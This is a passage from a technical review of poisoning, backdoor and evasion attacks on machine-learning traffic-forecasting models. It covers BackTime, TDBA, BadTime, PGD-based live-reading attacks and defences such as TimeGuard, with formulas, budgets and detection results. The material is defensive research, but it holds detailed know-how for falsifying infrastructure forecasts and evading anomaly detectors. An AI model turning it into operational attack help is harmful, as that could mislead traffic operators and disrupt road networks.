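An attacker who can't edit existing records may still be able to submit new ones, for instance from simulated phones. Wang and colleagues adapted their method to this case by copying a real data point near the margin and moving the copy. They compared it with an existing targeted attack they call MaxLoss. At each step, MaxLoss adds the point on which the current model and the target model differ most in their training error.

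| Attack | Points added to reach the target | Result with two outlier detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-derivative | 9 | None detected |
| MaxLoss | 4 | All detected |

The detectors were a one-class SVM, which learns a boundary around normal data, and an isolation forest, which flags points that are easy to separate from the rest. MaxLoss needed fewer points because it could place them far from any real vehicle, but this also made them easy to spot. The semi-derivative attack kept its points close to the real data. The number of poisoned points is therefore a poor measure of an attack's danger.

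The detectors missed all nine points even though they had learned from clean data, an advantage that an operator with a contaminated archive would not have. But thirteen points and one pair of features are too few to estimate a general detection rate. A version of MaxLoss restricted to realistic values might also have escaped detection, though it might have needed more points.

### A guarantee of reaching the target

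The 2024 experiments showed the attack reaching a target without proving that it always would. In their 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the attack gets steadily closer to any target that some permitted change to the data could produce. With G now standing for the squared distance from the target, their result is

G after the next step ≤ (1 − σ/L) × G now

L is an upper limit on how sharply G curves as the data changes, and σ is a lower limit. If σ is a tenth of L, each step removes at least 10% of the remaining squared distance. After 22 steps, less than a tenth of the squared distance is left, but the distance itself may still be about 31% of its starting value.

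The proof assumes that the victim's model has a single solution, that this solution is Lipschitz continuous, and that G is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction. The researchers write that a squared distance is strongly convex, which is true if G is treated as a function of the model's parameters. But the attacker changes the data, and many datasets can produce the same model. In the five-point example, raising the first and fourth speeds by 1 mph and lowering the second and third by 1 mph leaves the line unchanged. G is flat in that direction, so the guarantee does not apply even to this simple regression.

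The proof assumes that each step takes the best direction over the whole dataset, but the algorithm moves only one point at a time, so the guarantee does not apply to the algorithm. The attack can still work, but the evidence for this is experimental.

The paper reports one experiment, on a model that detects lane changes. The experiment used vehicle tracks from the US-101 freeway, recorded every tenth of a second as part of NGSIM, a public collection of trajectory data. The model, an SVM, used a vehicle's sideways speed and its distance to the vehicle in front to predict whether it would change lanes. Before the attack, all of the model's lane-change predictions were correct, and it found 93% of the actual lane changes.

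The target was again equal weights for the two features, which started at −7.64 and −13.34. Small changes to four data points were enough to reach it, and the gradient attack again stopped early. This confirms the earlier result on a second dataset, but only for another two-feature SVM and the same kind of target. The 2024 study had also run the queue-length and car-truck attacks on NGSIM data, where the semi-derivative method again moved the models further than the gradient method.

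### Poison designed on a different model

All these experiments use white-box attacks. An attacker without access to the victim's model would have to design the poisoned data on a surrogate model and hope that the victim's model learns the same error. The effect can depend heavily on which model the victim uses. In the five-point example, raising the last speed by 10 mph raises the line's forecast by 8 mph, but it raises the average of the five speeds by only 2 mph and doesn't change their median. An attack designed on the line would therefore do little to a model that relied on historical averages.

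Poisoned data can also fail in more ways than a false live reading, because the victim may clean its archive before training, mix in data from other sources, or start training from different random values. Liu and colleagues and Zhang used surrogates to mislead forecasters, but they attacked live inputs to finished models, so their results can't simply be carried over to training data. Experiments on classifiers in other fields suggest that poisoning transfers between models, to a degree that depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is.

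The 2024 study describes transfer as a promising way to attack deep-learning traffic models, whose structure and data an attacker often does not know. The same research group has also studied transfer in separate work on network traffic forecasters. Wang and colleagues (2025) cite the 2024 study as an example of attacks that alter only a small part of the data and stay within the range of real vehicle speeds.

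### Full knowledge and small models

Wang and colleagues concede that assuming full knowledge of the model and its training data may be unrealistic in many cases, but they defend the assumption as a way to measure the worst outcome. This is reasonable for testing a defence. However, a method that improves its attack step by step can miss a more damaging combination of changes, so the results show serious damage but not necessarily the worst possible.

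The assumption is especially demanding for the queue model, because an attacker would need the travel times of the other vehicles in the cycle before deciding how to alter one, and the signal controller uses the estimate in real time. But the attack also exploits the fact that the first and last vehicles in the queue matter most, which anyone who knows that the system fits a line can work out without seeing any data.

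The small size of the models is a bigger obstacle to applying these results to traffic forecasters. In the five-point example, the last reading has a weight of 0.8 in the next forecast. With n evenly spaced readings that weight is 4/n, so the same 10 mph change moves the forecast by 0.8 mph with 50 readings and by 0.08 mph with 500. A single sensor produces 8,640 five-minute readings in 30 days. Six altered points could hardly have the same effect on a model trained on that many readings, unless they had unusual weight.

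The weight of one reading in a fitted line is only a rough guide to how hard a large forecaster would be to poison. Unlike a fitted line, which averages its data, a neural network can learn a response to a rare pattern from relatively few examples, which makes triggers possible. When several parties train a forecaster jointly, an attacker may also be able to send it a poisoned model update without touching the training data.

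The method would also be difficult to scale up. It refits the victim's model after every step, which takes almost no time for a regression line but could take hours for a large neural network. It also relies on the model having one locally best solution, while a neural network can reach many different solutions from the same data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the second problem and are working on a version for models with a set of solutions. They defend their choice of victim models in the 2024 study by arguing that regression lines and SVMs are still widely used in transport because they are simple and efficient.

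## Backdoors in forecasting models

General poisoning makes a model's forecasts wrong on ordinary data, so an operator who compares them with later readings may notice the errors. A backdoored model passes that check because its forecasts go wrong only when the trigger appears in the most recent readings. It then produces a forecast that the attacker chose before training, called the target pattern.

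Backdoor research began with images and text. *BackTime* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended it to models that forecast many related series at once, and tested the attack on Californian traffic counts.

### Why forecasting is a harder target

An attacker plants a backdoor in an image classifier by adding a small mark to some training pictures and changing their labels. A forecasting model has no separate labels, because its correct answers are the later readings in the same archive. The attacker therefore has to write the trigger into one stretch of readings and the target pattern into the stretch that follows, and both have to look like real traffic. The attack can also succeed only partly, with a forecast that follows the target pattern loosely or for only part of its length.

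Overlapping windows add another difficulty. A forecaster trains on short windows of the archive, each starting one step after the last. Suppose a window has 12 past and 12 future readings, the trigger fills four readings and the target pattern fills the next seven. The window whose forecast begins right after the trigger has the whole trigger in its past and the whole pattern in its future. In the next window, the first reading of the pattern is already in the past, which leaves six to forecast. In the previous window, the last reading of the trigger is in the future that the model has to predict. Lin and colleagues therefore design the trigger using only windows with the whole trigger in the past, and weight each by the share of the pattern still to be forecast (7/7, 6/7, 5/7 and so on).

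Timing also limits the attacker once the model is in use. An attacker who wants to falsify the 8:00 reading must choose the value before 8:00, so the trigger can depend only on earlier readings.

### How BackTime works

The attacker first picks any set of sensors in the network. The main tests used 30% of the sensors, which is about 107 of the 358 in the PEMS03 dataset. Each chosen sensor carried both the trigger and the target pattern.

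The attacker chooses which time steps to poison by training an ordinary forecaster on the clean archive and taking the 3% where its error is highest. This criterion comes from an experiment in which Lin and colleagues sorted time steps into ten groups by a clean model's error and poisoned one group at a time with a fixed trigger. Poisoning the high-error groups implanted the backdoor most effectively. A plausible reason is that the model has no good rule for predicting those time steps, so it readily learns one based on the trigger.

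A small neural network then generates the trigger. It compares the slow components of the chosen sensors' histories, such as trends and daily cycles, to find out which sensors behave alike, because a trigger that works on one is likely to work on a similar one. It then takes the six readings before the trigger and produces four offsets for each sensor. The attacker writes these values into the archive:

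trigger reading k = r + g(k), where |g(k)| ≤ 0.2s and k runs from 1 to 4

target reading k = r + p(k), where |p(k)| ≤ 0.4s and k runs from 1 to 7

Here r is the last genuine reading before the trigger, g(k) and p(k) are the offsets, and s is the standard deviation of the training data. If r is 200 vehicles and s is 100, the trigger stays between 180 and 220 vehicles and the target pattern between 160 and 240. The generator also has to keep the sum of the four trigger offsets near zero, which makes the trigger resemble ordinary jitter.

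The attacker does not need to know the victim's model. Instead, the attacker trains a surrogate model on the poisoned archive, adjusts the generator to bring the surrogate's forecasts closer to the target pattern, and repeats both steps. This approximately solves the two-level problem described earlier. The victim later trains its own model on the finished archive. To activate the backdoor, the attacker runs the generator on the latest live readings and overwrites the next four readings with the trigger, which takes 20 minutes with five-minute data.

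### Results on traffic data

The results below are for a cone-shaped target pattern. They are averages over three model designs, in vehicles per five minutes. PEMS04 appears to be the dataset introduced earlier as PeMS-D4.

| Dataset | Error on ordinary traffic: clean model | Error on ordinary traffic: backdoored model | Distance from target pattern: clean model | Distance from target pattern: backdoored model with trigger |
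|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 17.27 | 18.23 | 35.62 | 17.52 |
| PEMS04 | 24.34 | 22.60 | 46.82 | 26.17 |
| PEMS08 | 19.30 | 19.67 | 40.66 | 21.48 |

With the trigger present, the backdoored models' forecasts were about as close to the attacker's pattern as they normally are to real traffic. Ordinary accuracy fell by about 6% on PEMS03 and 2% on PEMS08. It appeared to improve on PEMS04 because the clean version of one design did unusually badly, but the other two designs became slightly less accurate.

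BackTime's careful trigger design did not always make much difference. On PEMS03, a random trigger achieved most of BackTime's reduction in distance from the target pattern, reaching 21.99 compared with BackTime's 17.52. On PEMS08, the random trigger reduced the distance only to 34.69.

The attacker also changes more data than the 3% figure implies. Each chosen moment involves 11 consecutive readings, so the attack can alter up to 33% of the time steps at 30% of the sensors, or nearly a tenth of the training data. The share is lower if the altered stretches overlap. Lin and colleagues report that the attack still worked with half as many moments.

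Two anomaly detectors, GDN and USAD, did little or no better than guessing at finding the poisoned time slots, even though both had trained on clean data. GDN learns how sensors relate to one another and flags departures from those relations, while USAD learns to reconstruct normal data and flags what it reconstructs badly. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random poisoned slot as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the three traffic datasets, GDN scored 0.53 to 0.54 and USAD 0.50 to 0.52.

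All three target shapes in these tests begin with a rise, and the datasets contain vehicle counts. Lin and colleagues expect inverted patterns to work similarly, but the experiments do not include a false slowdown in speed data.

### Delayed patterns

BackTime's target pattern starts immediately after the trigger and at the same time on every chosen sensor. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that attacked live readings in 2022, removed both restrictions in *Beyond Immediate Activation*. The trigger in their attack, TDBA, encodes a separate starting time for each sensor. In their scenario, an attacker makes the model forecast congestion on a main highway during the evening peak and, half an hour earlier, on the roads drivers would use as detours.

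The better version of TDBA brought forecasts to within 17.52 vehicles of the target pattern on PEMS08 and 17.21 on PEMS03, compared with 25.10 and 22.04 for BackTime. The test favoured TDBA because it gave each sensor a random delay, and BackTime can apply only one delay to all sensors. USAD again performed about as well as guessing, with AUCs of 0.49 to 0.53.

The tested delays are much shorter than those in the scenario, one of which is two and a half hours. The models forecast one hour ahead and the pattern lasts 35 minutes, so a complete pattern can start at most 25 minutes into the forecast.

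### Longer forecasts

A trigger's influence fades as the forecast reaches further ahead. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor designed for forecasts of 96 to 720 steps. With five-minute readings, 720 steps would cover two and a half days.

BadTime can place its trigger in different series from the one it falsifies. A neural network estimates which series most influence the target, and the attacker puts part of the trigger in each of them, at the delay where that series is most strongly linked to the target. The trigger starts as a copy of real data that preceded a pattern similar to the target pattern, and training then refines it.

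The attacker in this design also runs the training, for instance as a contractor hired by the victim, and can therefore change the training objective to give the few poisoned examples more weight. On one dataset of power-transformer readings, the distance from the target pattern was 0.312 with the changed objective, 0.561 with the standard objective, and 0.781 for a clean model. These distances are on a different scale from the traffic results.

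Across seven datasets and six model designs, BadTime reduced this distance by 57% compared with BackTime and raised the error on clean data by only 0.7%. At 720 steps on the transformer data, the distance was 0.505 for BadTime, 0.857 for BackTime and 0.960 for a clean model. Some of BadTime's advantage probably comes from its control over training, which BackTime does not require.

None of the seven datasets contains road traffic. They cover electricity, weather and exchange rates, so BadTime's performance on a traffic forecaster is unknown.

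GDN and USAD also detected BadTime poorly, with average AUCs between 0.44 and 0.63, although both could detect a crude control attack that shifted the same readings by three standard deviations. On three of the transformer datasets, they detected data poisoned by BackTime with AUCs of about 0.60 to 0.80, so BackTime may be easier to detect in other data than in the traffic tests, where it was nearly invisible.

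### A trigger on two sensors

Suppose sensors A and B are on roads that feed a freeway, and sensor C is on the freeway. An attacker wants the model to forecast a slowdown at C.

At many points in the training archive, the attacker changes four consecutive speeds at A from about 58 mph to 57, 59, 57 and 59, and at B from about 62 mph to 63, 61, 63 and 61. The attacker then changes the next seven speeds at C to 55, 50, 45, 40, 45, 50 and 55 mph. Some of these points come just before real slowdowns, where the false speeds differ little from the true ones. Others come from free-flowing traffic, where there are no ordinary signs of congestion to predict the slowdown, so the model has to learn to predict it from the small fluctuation at A and B. Xiang and colleagues found that using both kinds of points worked better than using either alone.

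Months later, the attacker writes the same fluctuation into the data from A and B between 7:40 and 8:00. Traffic at C is moving at 60 mph and its sensor reports this correctly, but the model forecasts a slowdown to 40 mph. An engineer who inspects the sensor at C will find nothing wrong. The seven false speeds add 6.7 mph to the average error at C over the next hour, which would barely change a network-wide average.

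This example is harder for the attacker than the published tests. BackTime puts the trigger on the target sensors, and BadTime usually selects the target too, because a series tends to be the best predictor of its own future.

The slowdown is also probably larger than BackTime's limits allow. If speeds have a standard deviation of 20 mph, the target pattern can fall at most 8 mph below the last genuine reading. A drop from 60 to 52 mph lengthens the journey by 15%, less than the 26% that Zhang considers enough to trigger rerouting. In traffic already moving at 30 mph, the same 8 mph drop would add 36% to the journey time. An attacker could exceed the limit to create a larger false jam, but the poisoned archive would be easier to spot.

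BackTime, TDBA and BadTime measure false forecasts but not their effect on routes or signals. *Mind the Intention* (2026) addresses such downstream effects in power distribution, with backdoors designed to disrupt the network operations that depend on a forecast.

### What the attacker must control

BackTime requires the attacker to be able to read and rewrite the training archive. In the PEMS03 tests, the attack changed readings from about 107 sensors at some 470 moments over 55 days of training data. That scale suggests an attacker who has access to a central database or publishes a dataset that others train on, rather than one who tampers with sensors at the roadside. BadTime requires control of the training itself, so it is a risk mainly for agencies that outsource training.

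Both attacks also need access to live data after training. In BackTime, the attacker must feed current readings to the trigger generator and then set the next four readings fairly precisely. Because the trigger's offsets nearly cancel out, averaging those four readings into one would remove most of the trigger. This defence is inferred from the attack's design and has not been tested, and it would also hide real changes in traffic.

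An attacker with this much live access could instead try to mislead an ordinary model directly. The backdoor's advantage is that the model has already learned to respond to a small, prearranged signal.

### Defences against backdoors

In *TimeGuard*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapted 13 defences from classification to forecasting and found that most gave little protection. Many look for suspicious training windows, but a backdoor may affect only 30% of the sensors in a window, and data from the clean sensors hides the poisoning. Others rely on the model learning poisoned examples unusually fast, but in forecasting the training errors on poisoned and clean windows become similar within a few passes through the data.

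Three defences that check live inputs were no better. The best had an average AUC of 0.551. One of the three took 278 seconds to process 200 PEMS03 inputs, compared with 2.5 seconds for the model alone.

Nguyen and colleagues' own method, TimeGuard, judges each sensor separately, so it can discard one sensor's part of a window and keep the rest. It begins with data that passes two tests:

- A second model can reconstruct the past readings from the future ones. A backdoor links the trigger to the target pattern, but not necessarily the other way round.
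- The readings do not closely resemble many other windows, since successful backdoors tend to produce clusters of near-identical examples.

Training starts on this data and gradually admits more, up to half of the archive. These are some of the results for PEMS03 under the BackTime attack, where a good defence keeps the first error low and makes the distance large:

| Defence | Error on ordinary traffic | Distance from target pattern with trigger |
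|---|---|---|
| None | 17.61 | 14.20 |
| Spectral, which filters out suspicious windows | 18.67 | 15.25 |
| Fine-pruning, which removes inactive neurons and retrains on clean data | 18.69 | 19.74 |
| PDB, which intervenes during training | 18.97 | 22.40 |
| TimeGuard | 18.05 | 39.30 |

Fine-pruning and PDB need data that the operator knows to be clean. TimeGuard does not, but it increased average training time by 58%.

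A large distance means that the forecast no longer follows the attacker's pattern, but the forecast may still be wrong. Against a fixed random trigger, TimeGuard's distance was 104.7 vehicles, about three times the 35.6 that Lin and colleagues measured for clean models on ordinary PEMS03 traffic. The comparison is rough because the experiments differ, but it leaves open whether the defended model's forecasts were close to the real traffic.

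Retraining a finished model on clean data can also weaken a backdoor. In Xiang and colleagues' tests on electricity and weather data, retraining on 5% of the original training data removed 18% to 52% of BadTime's effect, and retraining on 50% removed 86% to 95%. A victim with that much clean data and computing time has less reason to outsource the training. Error on clean data stayed close to normal throughout, so a victim could not use it to tell whether the backdoor was gone.

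An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in place and designs the attack to defeat it. The results above do not come from adaptive attackers. BackTime and BadTime make their triggers look normal but do not target a particular detector. Xiang and colleagues say that backdoors able to survive extensive retraining are a topic for future work. The main TimeGuard results also come from attacks that were not designed to defeat it.

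An adaptive attacker might defeat TimeGuard's first test by generating the trigger backwards from the target pattern, as one version of TDBA already does. This might do little harm to the defence, because removing that test barely changed TimeGuard's results. To evade the second test, the attacker would have to make the poisoned examples less alike, and Nguyen and colleagues' analysis of a simplified model suggests that this would weaken the backdoor.

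## Evasion: altering live readings to mislead a trained model

An attacker who can't reach the training data may still be able to falsify the live readings a trained model receives. The model's parameters stay fixed, so the attacker doesn't have to predict how the victim will retrain it. This reduces the two-level optimization problem of poisoning to a single level, which is to find the readings within the perturbation budget that maximize the forecast error.

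### Following the gradient

Suppose a small model predicts the next speed at sensor A as 0.7a + 0.2b + 0.1c, where a, b and c are the latest speeds at A and two neighbouring sensors. With readings of 60, 55 and 50 mph, the forecast is 58 mph. If the true speed is 60 mph, the squared error is 4.

The gradient shows how fast this error changes as each reading rises. Here it is 2 × (58 − 60) times each weight, or −2.8 for a, −0.8 for b and −0.4 for c. All three are negative, so lowering any of the readings increases the error, and lowering a increases it most. An attacker who can change each reading by up to 5 mph would lower all three by 5 mph. The forecast would then fall to 53 mph, 7 mph too low.

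Researchers call this single step the fast gradient sign method. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give a formula for images that works equally well for traffic readings:

x(next) = clip(x + α × sign(gradient))

Here x holds the current false readings and α is the step size. The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1, −1 or 0, so every reading with a nonzero gradient moves by a full step, even if its influence is small. This suits a budget that caps each reading separately, because changing one reading does not reduce how far another can move. If a reading has moved more than ε from its genuine value, clipping brings it back to that limit.

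With a step of 2 mph, the attacker in the example has lowered the readings by 2 mph in total after the first step and 4 mph after the second. The third step would lower them by 6 mph, but clipping limits the change to 5 mph. One large step would give the same result because the forecaster's weights never change. In a neural network, however, the influence of one reading depends on the others, so the right direction can change between steps.

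PGD could still stop at a local peak and miss readings that cause a larger error. To check for this, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around individual images, and the final errors were nearly the same each time. They concluded that an attacker who relies on gradients is unlikely to do much better. Their models classified images, so the conclusion may not hold for every traffic prediction model.

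### Replacing the unknown future

The gradient in the example depends on the true later speed, which an attacker altering live readings cannot know. Liu and colleagues used the model's own forecast, with a little noise added, in its place. They also estimated the latest readings from earlier ones, since an attacker may have to choose a false value before the genuine one arrives.

Without noise, the attacker in the example would use the forecast of 58 mph itself as the label. The error and gradient would both be zero, leaving no direction in which to change the readings. If noise makes the label 58.5, the gradient pushes the readings down, and if it makes the label 57.5, the gradient pushes them up. Liu and colleagues added noise to vary the direction of the attack, and in this simple case the noise alone determines it. This is enough for an attacker who only wants wrong forecasts, but not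 for one who wants a false jam on a particular road.

Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun (2021) had avoided this problem in *Spatially Focused Attack against Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks* by giving the attack a direction. If a sensor's current speed reading is in the upper half of the range, the attacker pushes its forecast towards the lowest speed in the dataset, and if the reading is low, towards the highest. The attacker then only has to guess whether the road will be fast or slow in a few minutes, and the current reading is usually a good guide. In their tests, this did more damage than treating the latest reading as the true future speed.

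### Saliency and masked updates

Few attackers could falsify every sensor, so they need a way to choose which ones to target. Liu and colleagues rank sensors by saliency, which measures how strongly the forecast error responds to each sensor's readings. In the small example, a is the most salient reading and c the least. For a real network, Liu and colleagues run a few steps of PGD, average the gradient over a batch of 64 examples and combine each sensor's gradients into one score. The attacker then chooses the 10% of sensors with the highest scores.

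The score keeps only positive gradients. A sensor can therefore score zero even if false low speeds there would do damage, so the score seems poorly suited to an attacker who wants to fake congestion. The ranking also changes over time. An attacker with access to a central database could switch sensors to follow it, but one who has tampered with particular roadside detectors could not.

The attacker then runs PGD again with a mask, which multiplies the gradient by 1 at the chosen sensors and by 0 everywhere else. Without a mask, PGD computes false readings for the whole network as a coordinated set. The attacker has to discard most of them, and the rest no longer work together as planned.

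The mask mattered more than the choice of sensors. The full method raised Graph WaveNet's MAE on PEMS-BAY to 6.13. Masked updates on randomly chosen sensors raised it to 5.90, while unmasked updates on salient sensors raised it to only 4.60, less than ordinary PGD achieved on random sensors.

The method's advantage also varied greatly between models. These are the network-wide errors when the attacker knew the model but not the future traffic. The last column gives the better of two versions of the attack:

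| Model and benchmark | Clean MAE | Ordinary PGD, random sensors | Salient sensors, masked updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet, PEMS-BAY | 1.98 | 4.99 | 6.13 |
| STGCN, PEMS-BAY | 2.83 | 5.79 | 10.26 |
| ASTGCN, PEMS-BAY | 2.36 | 5.23 | 5.29 |
| MTGNN, PEMS-BAY | 2.15 | 5.47 | 16.03 |
| Graph WaveNet, METR-LA | 6.35 | 7.89 | 7.94 |

Graph WaveNet's error roughly tripled on PEMS-BAY. It rose by only a quarter on METR-LA, but its error on unaltered readings was already well above the 3.60 mph that Li and colleagues had reported for forecasts an hour ahead. The small increase may therefore reflect the model's poor accuracy before the attack more than its robustness.

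The attack also raised the error of five-minute forecasts from 0.95 to 3.95, a larger relative increase than for hour-ahead forecasts. Liu and colleagues suggest that the attack is harder to design for more distant forecasts because the substitute label becomes less accurate.

### Where the bound on damage comes from

The bound given earlier for Liu and colleagues' attack, (λβC)^(2L) · ε² · η, limits the squared change in the model's internal values. The proof follows the false readings through the network one layer at a time.

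The attacker alters η sensors, and each contributes a squared change of at most ε², so the disturbance starts at ε²η or less. A layer then does three things to it:

- It multiplies the values by learned weights, which can enlarge a change by at most λ.
- It adds up the values from neighbouring sensors. No sensor has more than C neighbours, and this step can enlarge a change by at most C.
- It passes the result through an activation function, which can enlarge a change by at most β.

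One layer therefore multiplies the squared change by at most (λβC)², and L layers do so L times, which gives the exponent 2L.

Suppose λ and β are both 1, no sensor has more than three neighbours, and an attacker changes two sensors by 0.1 each on the rescaled speeds. The starting disturbance is then 0.02, so the bound is 81 × 0.02 = 1.62 with two layers and 729 × 0.02 = 14.58 with three. Many graph models average neighbouring values instead of adding them, which dilutes a false reading as it spreads, so real damage should grow much more slowly than the bound.

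The proof also treats ε as a limit on the change to a sensor's whole history of 12 readings. If ε instead limits the change to each reading separately, as it does with clipping, the squared change and the bound can both be 12 times as large. In either case, the bound applies to the model's internal values, not to speeds in miles per hour, and it does not guarantee the attacker any minimum effect.

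### One sensor, or no access to the model

Two earlier studies tried more restricted attacks. In one, Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun falsified the readings of a single sensor. They chose it by a score they call weakness, which is the number of sensors whose forecasts go wrong by more than 5 km/h when the attacker applies a fixed disturbance to that one sensor. Testing every sensor took 1,795 seconds, while a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines the best candidates so far, found the same sensor in 1,104.

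In a test on 200 Californian sensors, the attack changed the chosen sensor's readings by up to 15 km/h. Across three models, the average percentage error rose by 15% to 17% of its clean value, so an error of 4% would become about 4.6%. Random noise of similar size at the same sensor raised the error by only about 2%. At 17 to 22 of the sensors, the attack raised the error by more than 30%. The method requires white-box access.

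Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Diffusion Attacks on Graph-based Traffic Prediction Models*, drop that requirement by estimating the gradient from two queries to the model. In one query, the attacker shifts each chosen reading up or down at random by a small amount. In the other, the attacker shifts each by the same amount in the opposite direction. The difference between the two forecasts gives a rough estimate of the gradient for all the chosen readings at once.

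In the small example, the attacker might raise a and c by 1 mph and lower b by 1 mph, then do the reverse. The two forecasts differ by 1.2 mph, or 0.6 mph for each 1 mph of change. The attacker would therefore estimate influences of 0.6 for a, −0.6 for b and 0.6 for c, while the true values are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A single estimate can be badly wrong, but the random errors cancel when the attacker averages many estimates.

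This takes many queries. Zhu and colleagues allowed 30,000 steps of two queries each to design one attack, or up to 60,000 sets of false readings. An attacker probably could not submit that many to a live traffic service before conditions changed. The method looks more practical on a copy of the model, although someone who has a copy can usually calculate the gradient directly.

The attack lowered one-step-ahead forecasts by an average of 4 to 13 km/h in Los Angeles and 12 to 33 km/h in Hong Kong, depending on the model. False readings could range from zero to one and a half times the true speed. Zhu and colleagues suggest that Hong Kong's forecasts were more vulnerable because its traffic changes sharply within a day. Their attack budget may also explain the difference. Altering a sensor used one unit for each of its neighbours, and the attacker had 50 units. The average sensor has 14 neighbours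 in their Los Angeles network but only two in Hong Kong, so the same budget covers about four average sensors in Los Angeles and 25 in Hong Kong.

They also prove that in a graph network with L layers, a false reading can affect forecasts only at sensors within L connections of it. Most such models have three layers or fewer. In their tests, the effect was strongest at the attacked sensor and its near neighbours. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun, by contrast, found small errors across most of a 100-sensor network. One likely reason is that their model forecasts several steps ahead by using each forecast as input for the next, so an error can spread further at every step.

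### A false slowdown on one road

All these attackers try to damage forecasts across a network, whereas Zhang's attacker targets one road and knows little about the model or the traffic elsewhere. Zhang therefore distinguishes between the sensors the attacker can read, those they can falsify and those whose forecasts they want to change.

The attacker begins by estimating the readings they cannot see. One method fills each gap with the values that vary most smoothly over the road graph, so a sensor between neighbours at 60 and 50 mph would get about 55. The attacker then trains a surrogate model on public data and uses masked PGD to find false readings that minimise this sum:

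Σ ℓ(forecast, jam speed) + w₁ · |δ| + w₂ · R(space) + w₃ · R(time)

- **Σ ℓ(forecast, jam speed)** is the gap between the forecasts on the target road and a low speed that the attacker has picked. Minimising it pushes the forecast towards a jam, so the attacker does not need to know the true future speed.
- **|δ|** is the total size of all the changes. It encourages the attacker to leave most readings alone.
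- **R(space)** adds up the gaps between each sensor and the average of its neighbours. If a sensor reads 58 mph between two neighbours at 68, its gap is 10. If the neighbours read 60, the gap is only 2.
- **R(time)** penalises sudden changes of trend. For three consecutive readings it is the size of latest − 2 × middle + earliest. A steady fall from 68 to 66 to 64 mph scores zero, while 68, 68 and 58 scores 10.

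The default weights were w₁ = 0.02, w₂ = 1.0 and w₃ = 0.3. The penalties replace a fixed limit on each reading and favour false readings that spread and develop like a real slowdown.

Because of the spatial term, the attacker in the main tests falsified readings from the target road's immediate neighbours as well as from its own five sensors. This weakens the claim that the attack needs only a few sensors. If each sensor has 14 neighbours, as in Zhu and colleagues' version of the Los Angeles network, the neighbours could easily outnumber the road's own sensors.

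### Results on five models

Zhang compared this attack with an ordinary PGD attack on the same kind of target, limited to ε = 0.5. Each cell gives the MAE on the target road, first without an attack, then under the capped attack, and finally under the congestion-shaped attack:

| Model | METR-LA, mph | PEMS-BAY, mph | PeMS-D4, vehicles per 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet | 4.0 / 8.8 / 30.5 | 1.9 / 6.1 / 41.1 | 6.2 / 28.4 / 61.5 |
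| STGCN | 5.9 / 27.0 / 29.7 | 2.1 / 8.2 / 47.3 | 7.1 / 90.5 / 64.8 |
| DCRNN | 3.8 / 26.4 / 41.2 | 2.0 / 29.0 / 56.5 | 6.2 / 152.7 / 102.5 |
| STTN | 4.7 / 10.3 / 29.3 | 2.1 / 5.5 / 40.2 | 6.5 / 35.6 / 36.9 |
| STAGGCN | 6.5 / 14.4 / 105.0 | 2.1 / 6.7 / 76.4 | 6.3 / 85.1 / 137.2 |

Even the capped attack at least doubled the error in every case. The congestion-shaped attack raised the error even more in 13 of the 15 cases, all except STGCN and DCRNN on PeMS-D4. These are white-box results, which Zhang treats as an upper limit. The transfer attacks described earlier were most damaging on PeMS-D4 and against DCRNN. When working through a surrogate, attackers who had to estimate part of the traffic did about as well as those who could see all of it.

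Some of the largest errors are too large to pass for a traffic jam. If traffic is moving at 65 mph, a forecast of zero is wrong by only 65 mph. An average error of 105 mph therefore means that STAGGCN was often forecasting impossible speeds, which an operator could reject with a simple range check. Errors of 30 to 40 mph are more worrying because they look like real congestion.

The PeMS-D4 results are also hard to compare with other work. The clean errors of 6 to 7 vehicles are far below the roughly 24 that Lin and colleagues measured for clean models in their backdoor tests. The target road may have had unusually light traffic, which would make the relative increases look larger than on a busy road.

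### Which sensors are worth attacking

In four comparisons, Zhang chose five sensors by their number of connections on the road graph, by saliency, as a connected road, or at random. This is the MAE at the target sensors under attack, in mph:

| Way of choosing sensors | Graph WaveNet, METR-LA | Graph WaveNet, PEMS-BAY | STGCN, METR-LA | STGCN, PEMS-BAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of connections | 9.7 | 5.2 | 40.2 | 13.4 |
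| Saliency | 8.2 | 6.3 | 38.3 | 11.0 |
| Connected road | 8.0 | 6.2 | 38.3 | 12.0 |
| Random choice | 8.4 | 7.0 | 29.7 | 12.0 |

Saliency beat random choice only once, while counting connections, which needs no access to the model, did best in three cases, as noted earlier.

The 2021 results seem to contradict this. When Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun attacked the sensor with the most neighbours, one model's error rose by 4.5%, compared with 15.2% for the sensor their search had found. They suggest that a well-connected sensor is more robust because the model also draws on its many neighbours. Zhu and colleagues found that the best-connected sensors were the worst targets in most of their tests, but they had also priced these sensors highest, so the attacker could attack fewer of them.

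The difference probably comes from what each study measured. The 2021 attackers wanted to spoil forecasts across a network with a few false readings, and choosing the sensors carefully helps a great deal with that. Zhang appears to have measured the error at the chosen sensors, where direct control of the readings matters more than the sensors' position in the graph. An attacker who wants to fake a jam on a particular street has little choice of sensors.

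### How a network average hides the damage

If an attack adds e mph of error at each of k sensors in a network of N, the average error rises by k × e / N. In the earlier example of an extra 30 mph at five of 325 sensors, that is 5 × 30 / 325 = 0.46 mph. The network-wide MAE on PEMS-BAY would rise from about 2.0 to 2.4, which an operator could mistake for the effect of an unusually busy morning. If the attack lasts one hour and the operator averages over a day, the increase is only about 0.02 mph.

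By the same formula, the 2022 attack had to add about 1,350 mph of error in total to raise the average error by 4.2 mph across 325 sensors. That is nine times as much as in the five-sensor case, and most of it would be wasted on roads that don't interest the attacker.

Reporting forecast errors separately for each road would make a local attack easier to notice, but those errors may be calculated from false readings. An operator normally judges a forecast by comparing it with later readings from the same sensor. An attacker who still controls that sensor can keep reporting slow traffic, making the bad forecast look more accurate than it was.

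### From 58.6 to 31 mph

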